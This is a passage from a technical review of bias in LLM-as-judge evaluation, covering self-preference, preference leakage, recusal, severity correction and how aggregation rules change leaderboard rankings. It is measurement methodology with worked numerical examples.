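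*CAREBench* (2026), a benchmark on child safety, also found no strong pattern of self-preference, except when Gemini 3.1 Pro was the only judge. Of the benchmark's three judges, Gemini was the least stable and agreed least with human labels. The test assumes that a biased judge would report fewer failures for its own family than for others. It therefore compares one judge's results across candidates. The same method hid the favouritism of Yi's judge, so this evidence is weaker than that from the peer-review test.

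### When a candidate has learned from a judge

A judge may also favour a candidate from another maker if that candidate learned from the judge's outputs. Li, Sun and colleagues (2025) named this problem in *Preference Leakage* and tested for it with two small models, Mistral 7B and Qwen 2.5 14B. They trained one version of each on 30,000 answers by GPT-4o, another on answers by Gemini 1.5 and another on answers by Llama 3.3. The same three large models then judged contests between the versions.

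The leakage score measures how far a student's win rate from its related judge, w, exceeds the average of its win rates from both judges, w̄. It is (w − w̄)/w̄, averaged over the two students. If each judge gives its own student 62% of the wins and the other judge's student 38%, the score is (62 − 50)/50, or 24%. Because the score compares both judges on the same student, a student's higher quality doesn't by itself make its judge look biased.

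With Mistral as the student, the score was 23.6% for GPT-4o and Gemini, 16.4% for Llama and Gemini, and −0.1% for GPT-4o and Llama. A score near zero can mean that neither judge is biased, or that both reward the same features and favour each other's students equally.

The effect weakened as the judge and the author of the training answers became less closely related.

| Relation of the judge to the author of the training answers | Leakage score |
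|---|---|
| Same model | 23.6% |
| The author had itself learned from the judge | 19.3% to 22.3% |
| Same family and series | 8.9% |
| Same family, different series | 2.8% |

It also depended on the training method. Learning to imitate a model's answers produced the 23.6%, while learning from its choices between pairs of answers produced only 5.2%.

The judges could not reliably identify their own students' answers, so recognition is an unlikely cause. A small text classifier could tell the three kinds of student apart 82.4% of the time, which suggests the students had picked up a recognisable style. When another model rewrote the answers to remove style but keep content, the score for GPT and Gemini in one test fell from 17.5% to 9.0%.

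Preference leakage is harder to manage than family preference because developers seldom disclose what data they trained their models on. An evaluator can see that GPT-4o and GPT-3.5 come from the same company, but may not know that a candidate from another company was trained on GPT-4o's answers.

### How one level of favour reaches the verdict

If one of three judges raises its label for a related candidate by one level, the panel's mean verdict rises by a third of a level.

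Under the median, the effect depends on the other two labels. Let x be the related judge's label without favour, and let l and h be the lower and higher of the others. The median is x if x lies between l and h, and otherwise it is whichever of l and h is nearer to x. On a scale of whole levels, raising x by one therefore raises the median by a full level if

l ≤ x < h,

and has no effect otherwise. If the other judges agree, l equals h and favour of any size changes nothing.

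When a majority vote has no winner, the result also depends on the tiebreak. The table shows how much the verdict rises in four cases.

| Other two labels | Related judge | Mean | Median | Majority, lowest label wins ties | Majority, related judge decides ties |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 and 2 | 3 becomes 4 | 0.33 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 and 5 | 2 becomes 3 | 0.33 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 and 5 | 3 becomes 4 | 0.33 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
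| 2 and 4 | 3 becomes 4 | 0.33 | 1 | 2 | 1 |

If a related judge settles three-way splits, its full bias carries into the verdict, as it would for any deciding judge. If ties go to the lowest label instead, one level of favour in the last row creates a majority for the 4 and raises the verdict by two levels.

Averaged over many items, favour raises the median less than the mean only if l ≤ x < h on fewer than a third of them. If judges rarely give the same label and each is equally likely to be in the middle, a little favour has about the same average effect under both rules. Favour affects the median less than the mean when judges often agree, or when the related judge is usually the most severe or the most lenient. It affects the median more when that judge is usually in the middle, as GPT-5.4 was in the Office Comprehension Benchmark.

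The median's resistance to exaggeration doesn't help here, because it assumes a judge that aims for a verdict close to its honest opinion. A judge that favours an answer pushes the verdict up from wherever it would have been.

### What recusal does to the scores

One remedy is recusal, which leaves out a judge whenever it would grade a related candidate. *DLawBench* does this for candidates from a judge's own maker. Recusal completely removes the judge's favour towards those candidates, but it also means that the judge's severity affects only the other candidates' scores, the same problem as with the CompanionBench scores described earlier.

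Suppose two candidates, P and Q, both deserve a 3. Judge A grades half a level too high, judge B is accurate, and judge C grades half a level too low, but none of them favours any candidate. Q is unrelated to all three judges and gets 3.5, 3 and 2.5, with a mean of 3.0. P comes from C's maker, so C is recused, and P gets 3.5 and 3, with a mean of 3.25. P ranks above an equally good candidate only because C, the harshest judge, didn't grade it.

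Without recusal, favour of size x from judge C would raise P's mean by x/3, while recusal raises it by 0.25. In this example, recusal therefore distorts P's mean more than the favour would, unless the favour exceeds 0.75 of a level. More generally, if the severity errors of n judges add up to zero, recusing a judge with error e shifts the candidate's mean by −e/(n − 1).

Recusal can overturn a unanimous verdict. Suppose two models from different makers grade themselves and each other. The first gives itself a 5 and its rival a 4. The second gives itself a 2 and its rival a 3. Both consider the first model better, but if neither may grade itself, the first model scores 3 and the second scores 4. Olckers and Walsh cite work by Ng and Sun showing that this conflict between unanimity and the exclusion of self-grades is general. Ohseto later proved that, when grades come from a large finite set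 of numbers, no rule can exclude self-grades, follow unanimous judgments and also be monotonic.

An evaluator can fix this by correcting for severity before recusing any judge. The evaluator can estimate each judge's offset from candidates unrelated to any judge, or with one of the severity models described earlier. To compare the options, suppose every judge now adds 0.6 to the candidate from its own maker, and include a third candidate, R, from the lenient judge A's maker. All three candidates still deserve a 3.

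| Method | P | Q | R |
|---|---|---|---|
| All judges, mean | 3.20 | 3.00 | 3.20 |
| All judges, median | 3.10 | 3.00 | 3.00 |
| Recusal, mean | 3.25 | 3.00 | 2.75 |
| Severity correction, then recusal, mean | 3.00 | 3.00 | 3.00 |
| Judge B alone | 3.00 | 3.00 | 3.00 |

Plain recusal does worst, scoring two equally good candidates half a level apart. The perfect result in the fourth row assumes that the evaluator knows the offsets exactly. In practice the offsets are estimated with some error, which will be small if the judges have scored hundreds of the same items.

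Recusal also requires the evaluator to know which judges and candidates are related. The evaluator will miss candidates trained on a judge's outputs unless their developers disclose this.

### Balanced panels and statistical correction

A balanced panel has one judge from each maker and excludes none of them. Each maker's candidate then gets some favour, and the advantages cancel if they are equal, but often they aren't. In *Who Judges Matters*, adding the related judge to the other three raised a family's average support by between 0.9 points (Llama) and 2.1 points (Gemma), a quarter of each family's lift. Candidates from makers without a judge on the panel, like Q in the first row of the table, get no such advantage. A balanced panel is therefore a reasonable protection in contests among the makers on it, but not for a small company or a university that competes with them.

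A panel can keep all its judges and subtract the estimated favour from their scores. Spiliopoulou and colleagues recommend subtracting the terms s_j and f_F when human scores are available to estimate them. This correction uses more of the judges' information than recusal does, but the estimate must come from a similar task. In a test by Li and colleagues, GPT-4 favoured models that had learned from it by 17.8 percentage points, measured against human labels. An adjustment fitted on separate examples reduced this bias to 7.3 points, but instructing GPT-4 to avoid bias did not reduce it (18.3 points).

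Changing the grading procedure can also remove some of the bias. Yang and colleagues asked biased judges to pick the better answer separately for relevance, accuracy, depth, logic and clarity, then took the majority of the five choices. This lowered the bias by 31.5% on average.

*UDA* corrects judges' ratings without human labels. It rates the candidates separately for each judge using Elo, a chess rating system in which beating a stronger opponent counts for more. A small neural network then adjusts these ratings, partly based on how similar each answer is to the judge's own. The network is trained to move all the judges' ratings towards their average. Before the correction, judges rated themselves between 21% lower and 56% higher than the other judges rated them. Afterwards, the range was 15% lower to 4% higher, and the average correlation with human ratings rose from 0.65 to 0.81.

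However, the plain average of the ten judges' original ratings correlated at 0.89 with the human ratings. The correction improved single judges, but an evaluator who already had all ten would have done better to average them. Zhang and colleagues also warn that if most judges share a bias, pulling the rest towards the average reinforces it. Agreement alone was a poor guide in their test. When they withheld the information about the judge's own answer, the judges agreed even more closely, but the correlation with human ratings dropped to 0.51.

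### Rules under which no judge affects its own standing

A judge recused from scoring its maker's entries can still help its maker by marking down rivals. *Deterministic Impartial Selection with Weights* (2023) makes this point about peer review, where reviewers whose own papers are close to acceptance can gain by underrating competing papers, even if they declare every conflict of interest.

A selection rule is impartial if no voter can change its own chance of winning by voting differently. *Impartial Selection Under Combinatorial Constraints* (2024) describes a simple example by Alon and colleagues. The organiser randomly assigns each participant to one of two groups. Only the first group votes, and only members of the second can win, so no vote affects the voter's own chance of winning.

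Making the rule impartial can mean choosing winners with fewer votes. A participant who deserves to win has a one-in-two chance of being eligible, and each of its supporters has a one-in-two chance of voting. On average, a quarter of the best participants' votes can therefore count for them. The rule thus guarantees winners with, on average, at least a quarter of the highest possible number of votes.

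Rules without randomness can do much worse. Suppose two participants vote for each other and the rule picks the first. If the second withdraws its vote, its own result must not change, so the first still wins with no votes, even though the second has one. For a single winner, *Optimal Impartial Selection* (2013) shows that no impartial rule, even with randomness, can guarantee more than half the votes of the most popular participant. *A Near-Optimal Mechanism for Impartial Selection* (Bousquet, Norin and Vetta, 2014) proves that the loss can become very small if the most popular participant has enough votes, but a panel of three to five judges has too few voters for that.

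These rules also serve a different purpose. They prevent strategic voting, for which the evidence comes from people, and they select winners, whereas a leaderboard has to rank every candidate. For AI judges, the practical version is to use only judges whose makers have no candidate in the ranking. No judge can then affect its maker's place, and every candidate faces the same panel, so differences in how severely judges score can't cause the error they cause under recusal.

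Good judges with no stake in the result can be hard to find. If Anthropic, Google and OpenAI all have candidates, their models can't serve, and the remaining judges may be less accurate or may have trained on those companies' outputs. An evaluator with some human labels can check whether the unrelated judges are accurate enough. If they aren't, it is better to correct for each judge's severity and then recuse judges from scoring candidates they are related to, if enough judges remain for each candidate. For tasks with an answer key, the peer-review results suggest that keeping every judge does little harm.

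## How aggregation changes the order of a leaderboard

A leaderboard averages hundreds or thousands of verdicts, which removes some of the errors described above but not others. The order of the candidates can therefore be wrong even when the scores look precise.

### What a candidate's score contains

Let y be the label that judge j gives candidate c on one item. A simple model splits it into four parts:

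y = q_c − s_j + f_cj + e.

Here q_c is the candidate's quality, s_j is the judge's severity, f_cj is the extra credit this judge gives this candidate on every item, and e is the noise on this particular item. If all candidates have the same judges and the same items, the difference between the mean scores of P and Q is

(q_P − q_Q) + (f̄_P − f̄_Q) + (ē_P − ē_Q),

where the bars mark averages. Severity drops out because it lowers both scores equally. Under recusal it stays in, since P and Q then have different judges.

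Using four times as many items halves the typical size of the noise. The noise includes mistakes that judges share on single items, as long as those mistakes don't consistently help the same candidate. Adding items doesn't reduce judges' favour towards a candidate, because it is present on every item. Part of this favour is specific to one judge, and part comes from a preference that most judges share, such as one for long answers.

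| Part of the score | Effect of more items | Effect of more judges of different kinds |
|---|---|---|
| Severity, same panel for all | Already cancels | Already cancels |
| Noise | Shrinks | Shrinks, but slowly if judges share mistakes |
| One judge's favour | Stays | Shrinks |
| Shared taste | Stays | Stays |

*Swapping the Judge Changes the Ranking* (Han and Kim, 2026) gives figures for both kinds of favour. Five judges from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google compared pairs of answers from 4,000 Chatbot Arena contests between nine systems. In each contest, a user had already voted for one of the two answers. The table shows the judges' score for each maker's systems minus the voters' score, counting a win as 1 and a tie as 0.5.

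| Maker of the systems | Range over the five judges | Average of the five |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | −0.110 to +0.245 | +0.04 |
| Google | −0.114 to +0.155 | +0.07 |
| OpenAI | −0.074 to +0.125 | +0.03 |
| Mistral | −0.159 to −0.066 | −0.12 |
| Alibaba | −0.190 to −0.032 | −0.12 |

The five judges disagreed widely about Anthropic's systems, but their average score differs from the voters' by only 4 percentage points. For the Mistral and Alibaba systems, all five gave lower ratings than voters did, so their average is 12 points below the voters'. A larger panel of similar judges would have the same problem. The voters aren't necessarily right, however, and Mistral and Alibaba had only one system each.

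The formula assumes that a severe judge lowers every label by the same amount. *LLMs Judging LLMs* (2025) assumes only that judges treat all candidates alike. This is enough to recover the ranking with two labels, but not with three or more. With two labels, if a judge passes good outputs more often than bad ones, the candidate with more good outputs has the higher pass rate.

Suppose a judge's average label is 1.2 for outputs that deserve a 1, 2.6 for those that deserve a 2, and 2.8 for those that deserve a 3. If all of candidate P's outputs deserve a 2, P scores 2.6. If three quarters of candidate Q's outputs deserve a 3 and the rest deserve a 1, Q scores 2.4. P ranks first even though Q deserves the higher average, 2.5 against 2, and the judge's errors don't depend on which candidate produced the output.

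### A narrow interval around the wrong order

Suppose P's quality is 0.10 higher than Q's, but the panel's taste is worth 0.20 to Q. The expected difference between their scores is then −0.10. If the difference on a single item has a standard deviation of 1.2, typical results look like this:

| Items | 95% confidence interval for P minus Q | Chance that Q ranks first |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | −0.34 to +0.14 | 80% |
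| 900 | −0.18 to −0.02 | 99% |
| 10,000 | −0.12 to −0.08 | Almost 100% |

The true difference of +0.10 lies inside the first interval but outside the other two, so adding items only makes the evaluator more confident in the wrong leader. The intervals correctly predict what the same panel would find on new items of the same kind, but they don't cover what another panel, or people, would find.

Han and Kim's results show how much the choice of panel can matter. In 23 pairs of systems, voters gave one system at least 60% of their votes. For each of these pairs, Han and Kim drew samples of 25, 50 and 100 verdicts from each judge and checked whether at least 95% of the samples favoured the voters' choice.

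| Judge | Kendall's tau with the voters' ranking | Pairs in the opposite order, out of 36 | Clear pairs where no sample size was enough, out of 23 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.89 | 2 | 1 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 0.89 | 2 | 1 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 0.67 | 6 | 6 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.67 | 6 | 8 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 0.17 | 15 | 16 |
| Majority of all five | 0.78 | 4 | 3 |

For Haiku and Flash-Lite, 25 verdicts were enough on 22 of the 23 pairs, while eight pairs needed 50 or more human votes. These two judges were therefore less noisy than individual voters. The other three judges often ranked a pair in the wrong order or showed almost no difference, and more verdicts of the same kind didn't fix this. The majority vote did better than these three but worse than Haiku and Flash-Lite.

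Luna ran with reasoning turned off, which may explain its poor result. With only nine systems, the tau values alone aren't enough to tell systematic favour from random disagreement. The differences by maker are better evidence of favour.

Evaluators without human labels sometimes check a result with a second judge from another company. This can expose an unreliable judge, but two judges may agree and both be wrong. Haiku and Flash-Lite each matched the voters on 22 of the 23 pairs and missed the same one, so requiring them to agree removed no errors. Requiring Luna to agree with either of them removed most of Luna's errors, but left only eight pairs with a conclusion.

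### Where to take the median

Even when the labels stay the same, the leader can depend on the aggregation rule used at each step. Here, candidate P has the three sets of labels from the running example, and candidate Q's labels are closer together.

| Item | P's labels from judges A, B, C | Mean | Median | Q's labels from judges A, B, C | Mean | Median |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2, 2, 5 | 3.00 | 2 | 2, 3, 3 | 2.67 | 3 |
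| 2 | 2, 4, 5 | 3.67 | 4 | 3, 4, 4 | 3.67 | 4 |
| 3 | 1, 3, 5 | 3.00 | 3 | 2, 3, 4 | 3.00 | 3 |
| Average | | 3.22 | 3.00 | | 3.11 | 3.33 |

P leads if the evaluator takes the mean across judges and then the mean across items. Q leads if the evaluator takes the median across judges and then the mean across items. If the evaluator takes the median at both steps, P and Q tie at 3.

On average, judges A and B label Q higher than P, by 0.67 and 0.33 respectively. Judge C labels P higher by 1.33, which outweighs the other two differences combined under the mean but not under the median.

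Switching from means to medians lowers P's score by 0.22 and raises Q's by 0.22. P therefore loses 0.44 relative to Q, which is more than its lead of 0.11, so Q moves ahead. If C were equally lenient towards both candidates, the two scores would usually change by similar amounts in the same direction, and the order would stay the same.

An evaluator can make this calculation for any leaderboard with stored labels. The DLawBench comparison reported earlier gives only absolute changes, so it doesn't show whether the ranking would change.

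### JuStRank and the second step

*JuStRank* (Gera, Boni et al., 2024) tested several rules for turning one judge's scores into a ranking of systems. It collected 1.5 million scores from 48 judges, covering the answers of 63 systems to 500 prompts. Ten language models each counted as four judges, one per grading method. The other eight judges were reward models, which output a number instead of text.

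Gera and colleagues used each judge's scores to rank systems by mean, median, win rate and Bradley–Terry strength. They then compared these rankings with the one from Chatbot Arena's voters. The win rate is how often a system's score beats another system's on the same prompt. The Bradley–Terry model gives each system a strength, and the gap between two systems' strengths determines how often one beats the other.

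Among the language models, agreement with voters depended mainly on which model was the judge, and then on the grading method. The effect size (partial eta squared, which runs from 0 to 1) was 0.81 for the judge model and 0.51 for the grading method. It was 0.02 for the aggregation rule, which was not statistically significant.

The finding that the rule hardly matters is mainly about the mean, the win rate and Bradley–Terry. Many systems had the same median score, so Gera and colleagues could use the median for only a handful of language-model judges, whose scores came from probabilities and were nearly continuous. On a five-level scale, the median of 500 labels can take only nine values, including midpoints, so at least seven of the 63 systems must share a score. The finding also concerns one judge at a time, so it doesn't show how to combine the labels of a panel.

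The judges shared preferences here too. Most overrated the model Athene-70B, often ranking it first, and underrated GPT-4-0613. Voters ranked GPT-4-0613 27th, but its median rank among the judges was 38th.

Later work also treats aggregation as a choice to test. *Re-evaluating Automatic LLM System Ranking for Alignment with Human Preference*, by Gao, Liu and colleagues, lists it as one of four components of an automatic ranking, along with the prompts, the judge and the type of evaluation. Han and Kim tested the common view that judges rank systems well even when they misjudge many single answers. They predicted a median tau above 0.8 but found 0.67. Nine fairly strong systems are probably harder to order than 63 systems of very different ability.

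### Ties between outputs and between candidates

Coarse scores also hide differences between single outputs. In *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (Landesberg, 2026), GPT-5 scored four answers to each of 5,000 prompts from 0 to 100. It used only about 20 different scores, and 67% of pairs of answers to the same prompt tied. Picking the highest-scoring answer, with ties broken at random, achieved only 21% of the improvement over random choice that perfect choice would have achieved.

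Landesberg then took 7,000 pairs and asked the same judge directly which answer was better.

| Method | Pairs tied | Share of the possible gain |
|---|---|---|
| Separate scores | 59.8% | 21.1% |
| Direct comparison | 3.9% | 61.2% |

When two answers' scores tied but the reference labels favoured one, the direct comparison picked the favoured answer 78.5% of the time, so the judge could distinguish many answers it had scored equally. The gain may be smaller elsewhere, because 500 of the pairs included a deliberately bad answer, and direct comparison helped less consistently when the task was to choose among four answers.

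Two outputs tie more often on a panel's median grade than on a single judge's grade. Suppose each judge gives 60% of outputs a 4, 20% a 3 and 20% a 5, at random. Two outputs then tie 44% of the time with one judge, 65% with the median of three judges, and 26% with their mean. The median pulls grades towards the most common label, so a panel that uses it can distinguish fewer outputs than one of its members can.

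Ties between median grades matter less when a leaderboard averages many verdicts. In *JuStRank*, scoring responses separately gave slightly better rankings than comparing them with those of a fixed reference system (an average tau of about 0.75 against 0.71). But more items don't help if the better candidate's lead never changes the median. An evaluator who prefers median grades can add direct comparisons for candidates with nearly equal scores.

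When candidates have the same median, ranking them requires a further rule, such as the one in majority judgment. More often, two scores differ by less than their uncertainty. Arena (2026), the company behind Chatbot Arena, publishes confidence intervals and shows the resulting ties.

Two candidates can differ significantly even when their confidence intervals overlap. Suppose they score 3.60 and 3.50, each with a standard error of 0.04, so their 95% intervals overlap. If both answered the same items and their average scores have a correlation of 0.6, the standard error of the difference is only 0.036, and the gap of 0.10 is 2.8 times that. People who build leaderboards should therefore test the difference itself. If they count candidates as tied when the test can't separate them, the ties may not divide the candidates into distinct groups, since P may tie with Q and Q with R while P is clearly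 ahead of R.

### Weighting judges by estimated reliability

In the ordinary Bradley–Terry model, the probability that X beats Y is

1 / (1 + exp(−(b_X − b_Y))),

where b_X and b_Y are the candidates' strengths. Xu, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *A Judge-Aware Ranking Framework for Evaluating Large Language Models without Ground Truth*, multiply the gap b_X − b_Y by a positive weight for each judge. With a gap of 1, a judge with a weight of 2 prefers X 88% of the time, and a judge with a weight of 0.2 does so only 55% of the time. The program estimates the strengths and weights together from the verdicts, without human labels.

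In simulations where judges differed only in this way, the method's 95% intervals contained the true strengths about 95% of the time. The ordinary model's intervals contained them less often as the data grew, because they shrank around biased estimates.

Xu and colleagues also applied both models to Chatbot Arena data with ten AI judges. The weights raised the rank correlation with a human-based ranking from 0.970 to 0.996 and moved GPT-4 from third place to first. However, GPT-4 was effectively tied with Claude-v1, since their strengths were 0.728 and 0.725 with almost identical intervals.

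The average interval was also slightly narrower with weights (0.264 against 0.278), but it was wider relative to the range of the strengths, which was 1.31 with weights and 1.93 without.

The method has no term for judges' biases, so a bias that several judges share can look like quality. Suppose X is better and Y is longer, and some judges usually pick the better answer while others usually pick the longer one. The last two columns show which candidate ranks first under each model given plenty of data.

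| Judges who usually pick X | Judges who usually pick Y | Without weights | With weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2, each 80% of the time | 3, each 80% of the time | Y | Y |
| 2, each 90% of the time | 3, each 80% of the time | Y | X |
| 3, each 75% of the time | 2, each 85% of the time | X | Y |

The fitted ranking is the one that makes all the verdicts most likely. Weights can't be negative, so judges who oppose that ranking get a fitted weight near zero, equivalent to tossing coins. In the first row, the majority shares a bias, and the model treats the two accurate judges as unreliable. In the second row, the weights correct the majority's bias because the accurate judges are more consistent. In the third row, the weights let a consistent minority overrule an accurate majority.

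*Who can we trust?* presents a similar model and finds that its judge weights strongly correlate with the consistency of the judges' preferences. A consistent judge that prefers X to Y and Y to Z also prefers X to Z. A judge that always picks the longer answer is perfectly consistent, so a high weight doesn't show that a judge is accurate. An evaluator should check the most heavily weighted judges against human labels.

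Katoch and colleagues include favour in their version of Bradley–Terry, as extra credit for candidates from the judge's own maker. On MT-Bench, the corrected and uncorrected rankings had a tau of 0.80, meaning they ordered about one pair in ten differently. The study doesn't show that the corrected order is better. It describes the verdicts as GPT-4's, and with only one judge, favour for OpenAI's models can't be separated from their quality. The correction also raised the candidates related to the judge, although removing favour alone should have lowered them.

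### Preferences that one ranking hides

The discussion so far assumed that the models have a correct order, but users may want different things, and then no single order suits them all. *Pluralistic Leaderboards*, by Haghtalab, Procaccia and colleagues, gives an example with six models, a to f. In one population, 60% of users rank the models from a to f and 40% rank them from f to a. In another, ten equally large groups each have a different ranking, but every group's favourite is a, b or c. Both populations produce the same pairwise results, so Bradley–Terry ranks the models from a to f in both.

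In the second population, a user who tries the top three models will find a favourite, but in the first, 40% of users see only the three models they like least. Haghtalab and colleagues propose a condition called local stability to prevent this. It requires that, for every k, at most one user in k prefers some lower-ranked model to all of the top k. The first population violates the condition at k = 3, because 40% of users, more than a third, prefer f to all of a, b and c.

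They also simulated users whose preferences clustered around the rankings for 20 types of prompt on Chatbot Arena. When users stayed close to those rankings, Bradley–Terry violated the condition for the top four and the top five. When preferences varied a lot within each cluster, it didn't violate the condition. Haghtalab and colleagues' alternative methods met the condition throughout, but they require asking the same user several questions, each depending on earlier answers, so they can't be used on an existing set of isolated votes.

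Another approach replaces the ranking with a maximal lottery, which assigns each model a probability. A model drawn at random with these probabilities wins at least half the time on average against any rival. If one model beats all the others, it gets a probability of 1. In the three-output cycle described earlier, each output gets a third. Adding an exact copy of a model only divides that model's probability, so a company can't crowd out its rivals by entering near-identical versions.

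Khalaf, Calmon and colleagues show in *Robust AI Evaluation through Maximal Lotteries* that the result can depend heavily on which groups vote. They divided Chatbot Arena's votes by prompt language. With all votes pooled, the lottery gave Gemini 2.5 Pro a probability of 1. They then chose the lottery with the best result for the worst-served language group.

| Model | All votes pooled | Best for the worst-served group |
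|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 100% | 36.3% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 0% | 29.7% |
| Llama 4 Maverick (experimental) | 0% | 27.4% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 0% | 6.7% |

For the five most divided pairs of models, two randomly drawn language groups preferred different models 42% to 47% of the time. The more even lottery somewhat lowered the win rate in the groups that the pooled result served best.

Both studies concern human users. Five AI judges are not a sample of those users, so a 3–2 split among them doesn't mean that 40% of people disagree. To find out whether preferences are divided, an evaluator needs votes or labels from the groups in question, and can then publish a ranking for each group beside the overall one.

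### What a leaderboard should publish

Readers can't recover the judges' labels from a candidate's final score, so they can't recalculate it under another rule. They need the following data.

| Data | What readers can do with it |
|---|---|
| Every judge's label for every item and candidate, with missing labels marked | Apply the mean, the median or a majority vote, and test differences between candidates |
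| The rule at each step, the order of the steps, and the treatment of ties and missing labels | Reproduce the published ranking |
| Each judge's exact version, prompt and settings | Repeat the grading and notice differences such as disabled reasoning |
| Known relations between judges and candidates, and all recusals | Recalculate scores without related judges |
| The language, subject or user group of each item | Look for preferences that the overall ranking hides |
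| Human labels for a sample of outputs from every candidate | Estimate favour and shared taste |

Applying a different aggregation rule to a leaderboard requires the individual labels, which in Arena's case are votes. Arena has released some of these, including the set of more than 135,000 contests from which Han and Kim drew their sample. It also released the code for its rankings in December 2025 and the full history of its leaderboards, which shows how scores changed, in April 2026.

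Privacy or copyright may prevent a benchmark from publishing the answers. Han and Kim released every verdict, an identifier for each contest and their code, but not the text of the conversations. Readers can still recalculate the rankings from these files.

A leaderboard can also save readers some of this work by listing each candidate's highest and lowest rank under the mean, under the median and with any one judge removed. In the example above, P and Q would both range from first to second.
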